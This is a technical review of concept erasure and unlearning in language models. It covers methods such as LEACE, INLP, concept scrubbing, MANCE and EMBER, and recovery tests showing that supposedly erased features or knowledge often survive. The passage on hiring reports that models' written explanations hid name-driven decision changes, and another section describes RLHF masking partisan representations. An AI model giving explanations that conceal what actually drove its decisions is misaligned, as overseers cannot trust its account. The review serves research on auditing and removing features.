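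Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can still differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be undetectable across all biographies and still detectable among nurses. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies and kept the existing profession classifier. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. The retrained classifier probably used remaining differences between men and women within professions.

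Ravfogel and colleagues partly address this by training each round's classifier on people from a single profession, chosen at random. A chatbot equivalent would erase age separately within arithmetic questions, film requests and every other kind of question. That requires labelled examples of each kind, which can't cover every new kind of question users might ask.

### Information in combinations

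Nonlinear information can survive even when every average is equal. For example, if a user writes "I disagree with Sam" and later "Sam says 18 − 12 is 5", neither sentence alone reveals whether the user believes the answer is 5, but the two together do.

Let z be +1 if the user believes the answer is 5 and −1 if not. Let the token at position 1 hold a = +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree", and let the token at position 2 hold b = +1 if Sam says 5 and −1 if Sam denies it. Then b = a·z, as the four possible cases show:

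| The user... | a | b | z (the user's opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with Sam, who says 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| disagrees with Sam, who denies 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| agrees with Sam, who denies 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| disagrees with Sam, who says 5 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a and b each average 0 both for users who believe 5 and for users who don't. Both have zero covariance with z, so LEACE changes nothing at either token. Fitting a single eraser to the pair (a, b) changes nothing either, for the same reason. But multiplying the two numbers gives a·b = a²z = z, which is exactly the user's opinion.

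A language model can easily do the equivalent. An attention head copies a to the second token, and the layer then computes |a + b|, which is 2 when z is +1 and 0 when z is −1. This takes only two simple neurons, one for positive values of a + b and one for negative values. Once the layer has written the result to the residual stream, the opinion is linearly readable and a later eraser can delete it, but an eraser placed before that layer has no effect.

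Real representations also contain nonlinear information of this kind. After INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier they tried did no better than chance, so the failure of a single nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the information is gone.

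Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear method from recovering a feature while leaving the rest of the activation intact, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a feature could be stored like an encrypted message, which looks random without the key. Erasers designed against one kind of nonlinear classifier have generalised poorly to others.

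### Re-entry from other tokens

LEACE is also open to the problem described earlier, in which an attention head copies the feature back from another token. Suppose an engineer applies LEACE to the final token at layer 10, and both groups now average 3.5 along the age direction there. At the earlier token "recess", children still average 5 and adults 2. At layer 12, an attention head gives "recess" a weight of 0.4 and copies its component along the age direction to the final token:

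- children: 3.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.5
- adults: 3.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.3

A gap of 1.2 has reappeared, even though the erasure at layer 10 was perfect. More generally, if gⱼ is the gap between group averages at token j, a head that attends to token j with weight αⱼ and transforms what it copies by a matrix V creates a gap at the final token of

α₁Vg₁ + α₂Vg₂ + ...

Erasing the feature at every token makes every gⱼ zero, so a head with fixed attention weights cannot recreate the gap. But the model computes its attention weights from the activations, and that computation is nonlinear, as is much of what happens between attention steps. Either can turn surviving combinations, like the two sentences about Sam, back into a difference between averages. Preventing re-entry therefore requires erasing at later layers as well.

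### Concept scrubbing and its cost

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used a procedure called *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer to all tokens. INLP was unsuitable for this because it removes so many dimensions that using it at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

An edit at layer 1 changes the activations at layer 2, so an eraser computed from the unedited model may no longer match them. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in order. It fits and applies the eraser for layer 1, runs the edited activations through to layer 2, fits the next eraser on the resulting activations, and repeats this through the last layer. Belrose and colleagues used about 4 million tokens for the fitting and up to 500 GB of storage.

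They removed parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open models, and measured how well the models still predicted text. The unit is bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
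| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The last column gives the score of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than this predictor. Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the number of deleted dimensions cannot explain the damage.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the erasure method. An older method that does not restore the average or adjust for correlations raised LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24, almost twice its score with LEACE. Some of the damage under LEACE may also be a side effect of the edit, rather than a result of losing part-of-speech information.

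These figures are weak evidence of how much scrubbing a user's age would degrade the model's predictions. Predicting practically every word requires part-of-speech information, which takes up 17 dimensions, whereas a feature with two values takes up one. Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on much narrower concepts. Scrubbing age would also raise a new problem, because age belongs to the whole conversation rather than to each token, as part of speech does. An eraser fitted to all tokens together makes the age groups equal on average over positions, but they could still differ at the final token, where the answer begins.

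### Overlapping features

LEACE minimises the total change to the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular feature other than the erased one is preserved. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) works out the trade-off such a guarantee would involve, as background to its experiments on small autoencoders.

Let v be the direction to delete and u the direction to keep, both of length one, with u·v = ρ. The edit P must satisfy Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Split u into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular unit vector s:

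u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

Apply P to both sides. The left side is u, and the term with v vanishes, so u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps. Dividing gives

Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

Since u and s both have length one, P stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). No linear edit that meets the two requirements can avoid this.

In the earlier example, the age direction was v = (0.6, 0.8) and the subtraction direction was u = (1, 0), so ρ = 0.6. Plain projection weakened the subtraction signal by 36%. The alternative is an *oblique* projection, which slides activations along v until they reach the line through u:

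(h₁, h₂) → (h₁ − 0.75h₂, 0)

It sends the adult's activation (2, 1) and the child's (3.8, 3.4) to the same point, (1.25, 0), and leaves u unchanged. But it stretches s = (0.8, −0.6) to a length of 1.25. At this degree of overlap the cost is mild, but it grows quickly as the directions converge:

| Overlap ρ | Component of u left by plain projection | Stretch needed to keep u whole |
|---|---|---|
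| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

Anything else the model stores along s, including noise, grows by the same factor. Later layers may never have received such large values in training. When |ρ| = 1, u and v lie on the same line, so no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

Accepting some error helps less than one might hope. Samanta and colleagues also show that if P stretches no direction by more than K, changes u by at most δ and leaves at most ε of v, then

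δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.99 and the engineer allows stretching by up to a factor of 2. Deleting v completely then causes an error in u of at least 0.72, so most of the feature the engineer meant to keep is lost or distorted.

The bound is consistent with the theory behind LEACE, which does not guarantee that u is preserved, but it does apply to methods that guarantee this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes one such method, SPLINCE, which erases a feature while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. If that covariance points in nearly the same direction as the covariance between the activations and the erased feature, SPLINCE has to stretch some other part of the activations.

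Overlap in direction is also different from correlation in the data. If most users who ask about subtraction are children, a question about subtraction is evidence of the user's age. An edit that keeps all the information about subtraction must therefore keep some information about age, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

### Why soft filters do not erase

Given these costs, it's tempting to shrink a feature instead of deleting it. One tool for this is a *conceptor*, a filter fitted to the directions in which activations vary when a model shows some trait. Its complement multiplies each direction by

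1 / (1 + α²λ)

where λ is the variance along that direction and α is a setting called the aperture. Directions with more variance shrink more, but for any finite aperture the factor is never zero.

A retrained probe can therefore undo the filter. If the filter shrinks the gap between children and adults from 3 to 0.3, it also shrinks the variation within each group to a tenth, so the groups overlap no more than before. The new probe only needs a weight ten times larger. In general, if h' = m + A(h − m) and A has an inverse, then any linear score w·h equals (A⁻ᵀw)·h' plus a constant, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

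Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to show or avoid seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, edited the activations, and trained a new probe after each edit to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. These are the averages on questions that neither the eraser nor the probe had met, with chance at 50%:

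| Edit | Dimensions removed | Probe accuracy | AUROC | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% | 0.928 | 0 |
| Conceptor filter | 0 | 89.3% | 0.928 | 0.001 |
| LEACE | 1 | 66.3% | 0.730 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 20 | 66.9% | 0.752 | 0.551 |
| Random directions | 20 | 89.1% | 0.927 | 0.439 |

The size of the edit is the squared change in the activations as a share of their total variation. The filter made no difference to the probe, but it was very mild. No filter fitted at this setting shrank any direction by more than about 17%. The algebra extends the conclusion to stronger filters, though rounding errors and the usual penalty on large weights could still hamper a real probe if the shrinkage is extreme.

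LEACE did far better, and it matched INLP with about a seventh of the change. But 66.3% is still well above chance, probably because the sample was small. In each run, Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE to 120 activations with between 1,536 and 4,096 entries each. LEACE guarantees exactly equal group averages only for those 120. New prompts have slightly different averages, so a small difference between the groups remains, and a probe can detect it. An engineer who edits a model using a few hundred prompts should expect a similar shortfall.

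A filter may weaken a trait in the model's output even if a retrained probe still detects the trait as well as before, because the model's later layers keep their old weights. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text in this part of the study, so their table cannot show whether this happens.

### Where the guarantee is enough

Linear erasure works best on the final output of an *embedding model*, which turns a document into one vector so that a search engine can compare documents, usually by taking the dot product of their vectors. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examines a common problem with these comparisons, which is that two documents may count as similar because they share a language or a source, even if they are about different things.

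The effect follows from the group averages. Suppose half the documents are German, with average vector m + d, and half are French, with average vector m − d. The expected dot product of two independently picked documents is the dot product of their groups' averages. This is |m|² + |d|² on average for pairs in the same language and |m|² − |d|² for pairs in different languages. Sharing a language therefore raises the expected dot product by 2|d|² on average, whatever the documents are about. LEACE makes the group averages equal, so d becomes zero and this increase disappears.

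In one multilingual search test, erasing information about language raised the share of documents whose counterpart came first in the results from 18% to 83%. Fan and colleagues also pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills and executive orders, erased information about the source, and sorted the documents into 21 clusters. They scored the clusters by *purity*, which measures how far each cluster consists of documents on a single topic. Purity rose for all ten embedding models and every combination of sources. The largest gain was from 0.332 to 0.524 and the smallest from 0.289 to 0.290. The edited embeddings did no worse on a standard benchmark of other datasets and tasks.

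The guarantee is enough here because nothing after the edit can bring the feature back. Each document is a single vector, so there are no other tokens to copy from, and no later layers process it. The comparison is linear in each document's vector, so it can't use the trick with a and b inside a single document. The labels are also reliable because each document's language is known. In the main tests, Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser to the same collection they searched. An engineer who edits a chatbot at layer 10 lacks most of these advantages.

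Even in this setting, the edit can remove too much. If newspapers write about crime more often than bills do, the source is correlated with the topic, so erasing information about the source also removes some information about the topic. Fan and colleagues warn that this may bias the similarities in a new way. They also point out that unlabelled confounders, such as an author's style, remain in the embedding.

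## Tests of whether an erased feature can be recovered

When a probe's accuracy drops to chance after an edit, the feature may be gone, or it may have moved somewhere the probe cannot detect it. LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail, so a nonlinear probe might still recover the feature. Researchers therefore test an erasure by trying to undo it, and such tests have overturned several claims of successful removal.

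### How a recovery test works

Suppose an engineer has edited a model to remove whether the user is a child. There are three common ways to look for what is left:

1. Train a fresh and stronger classifier on the edited activations, usually a small neural network, and test it on users it has not seen.
2. Restore a small part of the model to its earlier state, such as a single *bias* (a constant that the model adds to a score), and check whether the model detects children again.
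3. Retrain the edited model briefly on related text and check whether the old behaviour comes back.

The test needs a newly trained classifier because many erasers are trained against a classifier of their own. If that classifier's accuracy falls to chance, the eraser may only have hidden the feature from it without removing the feature.

A successful recovery is strong evidence that the information survived, as long as the test rules out two other explanations. The model may now answer "child" more often for everybody, so the test must include adults. The retraining may also have supplied the missing information. If an engineer deletes a fact and then fine-tunes the model on a paragraph that contains it, a correct answer doesn't show that the fact survived the deletion.

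A failed recovery is much weaker evidence. The classifier may have been too simple, it may have had too few examples, or the engineer may have looked at the wrong token. In the earlier example of the user who disagrees with Sam, a linear classifier fails however many examples it gets, while a small neural network succeeds. One useful check is to run the same classifier on the unedited activations. If it can't find the feature there either, its failure after the edit isn't evidence that the edit removed the feature.

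Like any probe result, a successful recovery also leaves open whether the model uses the information.

### Early failures

The fresh-classifier test goes back to *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), which studied a method that trains two networks against each other. An encoder turns a text into a vector, and an adversary tries to predict the writer's demographic group from that vector. Training rewards the encoder for vectors that are useful for some task but don't let the adversary predict the group. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors did substantially better than chance, so the encoder had learned to defeat that particular adversary without fully removing the demographic information.

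A year later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found a similar problem in word vectors. It examined two methods that substantially reduced gender bias as their designers had defined it, but the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", yet still have "receptionist" and "hairdresser" as its nearest neighbours. Someone who knows the stereotypes about those words can guess the one about "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias.

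*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) attributes another kind of failure to correlated features. If most children in the training data ask about subtraction, a classifier trained to detect children will partly learn to detect subtraction. Projecting out the direction it learned can then leave some age information in place and delete some information about the question.

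Both problems appear in an extreme case with two entries per activation. Let the first entry be 1 for a child and −1 for an adult, and the second 1 for a subtraction question and −1 for a film request. In the training data, every child asks about subtraction and every adult asks for a film. The classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin gives both entries equal weight, so the engineer projects out the direction (0.71, 0.71):

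| User and question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Child, subtraction | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Adult, film | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Child, film | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Adult, subtraction | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The edit completely removes age for users like those in the training data, but it also removes what they asked about. It removes nothing for other users. If the engineer tested a fresh classifier only on children asking about sums and adults asking about films, the erasure would look perfect. Recovery tests therefore need to include some users who don't fit this pattern, such as children asking about films.

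### A feature hidden by one bias

Samanta and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of a feature that a network hides without losing. Their autoencoders are very small networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. Each input lists the strengths of 16 features, and each feature is present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses the 16 numbers into 4, and a decoder tries to restore all 16. For each output, the decoder computes a score from the four numbers, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero:

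output = max(0, score + bias)

Sixteen features share four dimensions. In the main experiment, the researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one axis, as if a model stored "child" and "pensioner" as positive and negative values of the same number. They then kept the encoder fixed and penalised B's output to train the decoder to stop producing it.

The suppression seemed to work. Across 100 networks, B's output detected B with an average AUROC of 0.505, which is practically chance. The researchers then restored only B's bias to the value saved before the suppression, and AUROC rose to 0.815.

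An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose B alone produces a score of 0.5 and A alone a score of −0.5, and the suppression has lowered the bias from 0 to −0.8:

| Input | Score | Output, bias −0.8 | Output, bias 0 | Absolute value, bias −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A only | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The score differs between A and B throughout, but the low bias pushes both results below zero, where the decoder discards them. Restoring the bias makes the difference available to the decoder again.

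The last column shows a false recovery that Samanta and colleagues also tested. They made the decoder output the absolute value instead of replacing negative results with zero. B's output rose, but most when B was absent and A was present, and AUROC was 0.159, far below chance. A test that used only inputs containing B would have counted this as a success.

The genuine recovery was partial. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, B could be detected from the restored output in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the shared axis represents only the difference between B and A. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same value on that axis as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

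An engineer could delete the shared axis instead. In a separate set of 30 networks, this reduced the AUROC for B to 0.499 but more than doubled the mean squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE raised the error almost as much, to 0.044. Suppressing B at the output left A's error at 0.020. An oblique projection does not help, because the two features lie on the same line. The engineer can therefore either leave B recoverable or damage A.

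The shared axis explains the damage to A but not the recovery of B. Restoring the bias worked about equally well at every angle the researchers tried between the two features, including a right angle, where AUROC reached 0.811.

### When training does weaken the feature

These results all assume a fixed encoder, which cannot change how the four numbers represent B. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then did not recover B (AUROC 0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

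B's direction shrank mainly because B added error to the other outputs, not because of the penalty on B. When the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, the direction shrank just as much, to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the direction did not shrink at all. When the inputs can include B, it occurs independently of the other features, so it can't help to reconstruct them. Its contribution to the four shared numbers is noise to the other outputs, and the resulting error grows with the square of the direction's length. Training reduces that error by shortening the direction.

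Even then, some of B remained. A stronger, nonlinear classifier built from decision trees still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before the suppression. The trace was faint, since adding noise at 10% of the size of the typical activation reduced the AUROC to 0.502, which is about chance.

Other variations also changed the outcome. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only to 0.538, because the extra layer had changed during suppression. With a smooth output function instead of a cut-off at zero, suppression shrank B's output by 95% but left its AUROC at 0.851, so a small output may be just as informative as a large one.

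Samanta and colleagues tested toy networks and do not claim that language models behave the same way. The result about training the encoder may transfer especially badly. A user's age helps a language model predict vocabulary and topic, so ordinary training favours keeping it. Restoring a bias also requires a saved copy of the old one.

### Erasers that target nonlinear traces

If stronger classifiers can recover a feature after linear erasure, one answer is to erase more than the difference between the group averages. Suppose every adult has the value 0 on some entry, while half of the children have 2 and the other half have −2. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but any nonzero value identifies a child. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that looks for a projection after which the two groups have the same distribution,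 not only the same average.

LEOPARD measures how far it is from this goal by comparing pairs of activations:

mismatch = average similarity of two children + average similarity of two adults − 2 × average similarity of a child and an adult

The similarity of two activations at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. In the example, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.5 for two children, 1 for two adults and 0.135 for a child and an adult. The mismatch is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.23. With this measure of similarity, the mismatch is zero only when the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts the projection step by step to reduce the mismatch, and the engineer decides how many dimensions to keep. The more effective version applies LEACE first.

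Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on BERT's representations of short biographies. A neural network could predict gender from the original vectors with 99.4% accuracy. After LEOPARD reduced the vectors from 768 dimensions to 150, a newly trained network reached 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Some of that loss is inevitable because gender and occupation are correlated, but deleting 618 dimensions probably also removes much that is unrelated to gender.

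On tweets labelled by dialect, two older nonlinear erasers did better than LEOPARD. They reduced accuracy at identifying the dialect to 53.7% and kept accuracy at identifying sentiment at 73.9%, compared with 57.2% and 70.2% for LEOPARD. LEOPARD also works only for features with separate categories, so an engineer would have to divide age into bands.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit this kind of damage by moving each activation separately. Their starting assumption is that the activations a model produces from real text occupy only a small part of the available space, and that an edit which keeps them there does less harm to other features. MANCE runs for 60 rounds:

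1. Train a small neural network to predict the feature from the activations as edited so far. (MANCE retrains this network every eighth round.)
2. For each activation, find the direction that most changes the network's prediction.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which similar unedited activations also vary.
4. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

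Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on three features: gender in biographies, sycophancy, and the safety of a response. After each edit, they trained a new neural network to recover the feature, following Elazar and Goldberg's procedure. Each edit was also supposed to preserve a related property, such as profession when the feature was gender, and they allowed accuracy on that property to fall by at most one percentage point. Within that limit, the new network still scored 19.1 points above guessing on average after LEACE. Adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5 points.

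The results differed greatly between features. For sycophancy, an eraser that equalises the groups' averages and their main differences in spread was enough. The new network scored 56.3%, against 56.0% for guessing. For gender, the same eraser left 14.8 points, which MANCE reduced to about 1. The sycophancy result shows only that a probe could no longer predict the labels in a dataset, and doesn't show that an edited model would agree with its users any less.

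Results may be slightly worse in practice. Each score comes from 2,400 test examples, so chance alone can easily shift it by a point. Avitan and colleagues also seem to have picked the best editing round in each case by its score on the test examples, which would inflate the reported results. Their evidence for step 3 is also weaker than it looks. A version without that step left more of the feature and did more damage, but it also used one fixed step size for every activation, so either change could explain the difference.

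MANCE takes about eight minutes for one model, one feature and one layer on a current high-end GPU, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. Applying MANCE to new activations would be a larger computational burden, because it has to search for the neighbours of each one in every round, whereas LEACE uses one formula for all of them. A chatbot produces a new activation at each layer for each token, so using MANCE there would be very slow. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge this burden. They also say that a failed probe does not guarantee that nobody could recover the feature.

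### Neutral answers and partisan representations

Ordinary training can also hide a feature without removing it. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of responses that people rate highly. As a result, chatbots tend to give balanced answers about politics. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for partisan information behind these answers by comparing the Llama 3.1 8B base model, from before RLHF, with the Instruct model, from after it.

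Tam trained probes on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, a linear probe distinguished Republican tweets from Democratic ones with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then gave the Instruct and base models 84 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often continued them in a partisan way. For the Medicare opening, it predicted a disaster, while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally. The Instruct model's activations spanned a range of about 0.4 along the probe's direction, compared with 1.75 for the base model.

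In a further experiment, Tam added directions for particular kinds of political speech to both models' activations. When the added direction was for anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model completed "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a neutral description. Tam concludes that RLHF leaves the partisan representation in place and cuts its connection to the output.

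The first half of this conclusion is well supported for the Instruct model, since the probe could predict party from its activations. What RLHF preserved from the base model is less certain, because Tam trained no probe on the base model and acknowledges that the base model's scores along the Instruct model's direction may not measure partisanship. The steering experiment can't resolve this uncertainty. Tam notes that the added directions shifted the partisan score equally in both models, but this would happen in any model, because adding αd to an activation always changes its score along w by α(d·w).

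Saying that the connection was "cut" is also an overstatement. In earlier work on the same Instruct model, adding the whole partisan direction at layer 18 changed the text and sometimes reversed its stance. Intervening at that one layer was enough to bring partisan text back. The connection may be weaker than in the base model, or it may depend on directions other than the ones Tam added.

Tam suggests that a model that infers its user's politics during a long conversation might drift in the same way, but did not test this. One model of this size is also limited evidence for claims about RLHF in general.

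### Stored knowledge and facts about the user

A model's knowledge of political parties is stored in its weights. Removing such knowledge is called *unlearning*, and the usual test of whether it can be recovered is to retrain the model briefly. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) applied this test to 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War.

Most unlearning methods change the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. Suslik and colleagues suspected that these methods miss the *token embeddings*, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. Their addition to these methods, EMBER, breaks the vectors down into directions that several tokens share. It selects the directions that occur mainly in tokens from texts about the subject to be erased, and subtracts them from those tokens' vectors. After one such edit,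 Gemma 2 2B no longer recognised Harry Potter but could still describe Prince Harry.

The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased subject. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 84.4%:

| Method | After erasure | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
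| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU trains the model to give random-looking activations for text about the subject. CRISP trains the model to suppress sparse autoencoder features linked to the subject. SNMF breaks down activations inside the layers into shared directions, much as EMBER does with token embeddings. It then projects the directions linked to the subject out of the layers' weights. RMU appeared to have erased the subject completely when judged by the first column alone, but a few paragraphs brought most of the knowledge back.

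The paragraphs may have taught the models some of the answers from scratch, but this can't explain why the methods differ so much after the same kind of retraining. A badly damaged model might also be slower to learn anything. SNMF with EMBER did cause damage, lowering accuracy on related subjects from 92.4% to 76.4%. But RMU with EMBER scored higher on related subjects than RMU alone (81.6% against 78.0%) and still regained less, so damage probably isn't the whole explanation.

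Erasing a fact about the present user is a different task. The weights contain everything the model knows about Harry Potter before anyone types a word, so a permanent change to the weights can remove it. The user's age arrives with the conversation. What the weights contain is the ability to infer it, for example from the association between "recess" and children. If an engineer erased that association as EMBER erases Harry Potter, a teacher who asked how to organise recess would get worse answers. The model has to keep the concept of a child and stop applying it to this user. (There are exceptions. The Gemma models that Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned to assume every user's gender held that assumption in their weights, where unlearning could reach it.)

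The main worry with stored knowledge is that somebody will retrain the model, whereas with the user's age it is that later layers of the same model will pick the feature up again. Those layers' weights do not change during a conversation, so an edit that only hides age, as the low bias hid B, may be good enough. It becomes risky if the developer fine-tunes the model with the edit in place, because training could teach the later layers to use whatever the edit left behind.

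A recovery test for a fact about the user also has to cover more than one message. The engineer may have tested only the first message when the child mentions homework in the fifth, and the eraser's training data may not have included that cue.

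## Intervention experiments on user identity

Most experiments that edit a running model's representation of the user's identity measure how the model's answers change, not whether a probe can still detect the identity. The best results come from experiments on hiring decisions, and results from ordinary conversations are more mixed.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They varied the name and pronouns on each of 111 real résumés, using, for example, Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). The identity here is the candidate's rather than the user's, but an engineer can edit it in the same way.

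Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. The warnings seemed to work in simple prompts, where the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, consistently favouring Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

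Karvonen and Marks tested their affine edit on four open models. The edit moves both groups to the midpoint between them. To get each direction, they took the difference between the groups' average activations on synthetic scenarios, such as credit decisions, and divided each entry by its standard deviation. During the hiring task, they applied the edit at every token and every layer, for race and gender at once.

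The gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The synthetic scenarios contained none of the résumés or company descriptions, so the edit also worked on quite different text, including résumés whose only sign of race was a college affiliation. Earlier work that Karvonen and Marks cite had only halved racial bias in two smaller models, and its edit worked poorly on new prompts.

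The side effects varied by model. The interview rates are for the prompts with realistic details:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

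Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the model had interviewed 60% of Black candidates and 48% of White ones before the edit, for an average of 54%, raising the White rate to 60% would have closed the gap but raised the average by only 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap could have added roughly another 6. The actual rise was 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone. The measure of bias doesn't detect this because it compares the two groups, whose rates rose together. On the bare prompts, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points, so a check on those prompts wouldn't have revealed it either.

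The reported gaps near zero are also averages, so they show that neither group has an overall advantage but not how many individual decisions still depend on the name. If a new name turns five rejections into interviews and five interviews into rejections, the two interview rates stay equal even though ten decisions changed.

### Equal answers do not show that identity is gone

Karvonen and Marks do not report training a probe after the edit. They say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, and that the concepts themselves may survive.

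Their formula suggests that race remains linearly decodable. As LEACE proved, linear probes fail only if both groups have the same average activation. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the direction away from the line that joins the two averages, so the edit removes only part of the difference. For example, suppose the averages differ by (3, 2) and the two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Dividing gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) at length one. Giving both groups the same value along that direction leaves a difference of

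(3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72)

This has length 1.2, a third of the original 3.6. How much remains in a real model depends on how much the standard deviations vary, which only a new probe could establish.

Other work on high-stakes decisions confirms that a model can treat two groups equally in its answers while its activations for them differ. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. The model approved both groups at the same rate, yet the average difference between their activations grew with each layer until near the end. Adding multiples of this difference at sensitive middle layers reversed nearly all decisions. This worked in one direction, such as moving White applicants towards the Black average, but had little effect in the other. In Qwen2.5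 14B, the opposite direction had the stronger effect.

However, they added the difference at 5 to 40 times its natural size, so the result shows that an exaggerated signal of race can change a decision, but not that the signal from an ordinary name would. In a test closer to real use, they left the activations unedited and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt. Some of the new wordings produced significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even though a lender who had checked only the original prompt would have considered the model fair.

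*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hiring. The models hired demographic groups at rates that did not differ significantly, but they represented the groups differently along internal directions that influence hiring when researchers steer with them.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports the kind of test that is missing from the hiring study. It edited activations in Llama-2-7B so that the model would favour words for the other gender, and then trained fresh probes to recover the original gender:

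| Edit | Model favours the new gender | Probe recovers the original gender | Probe recovers profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Adding a fixed direction | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
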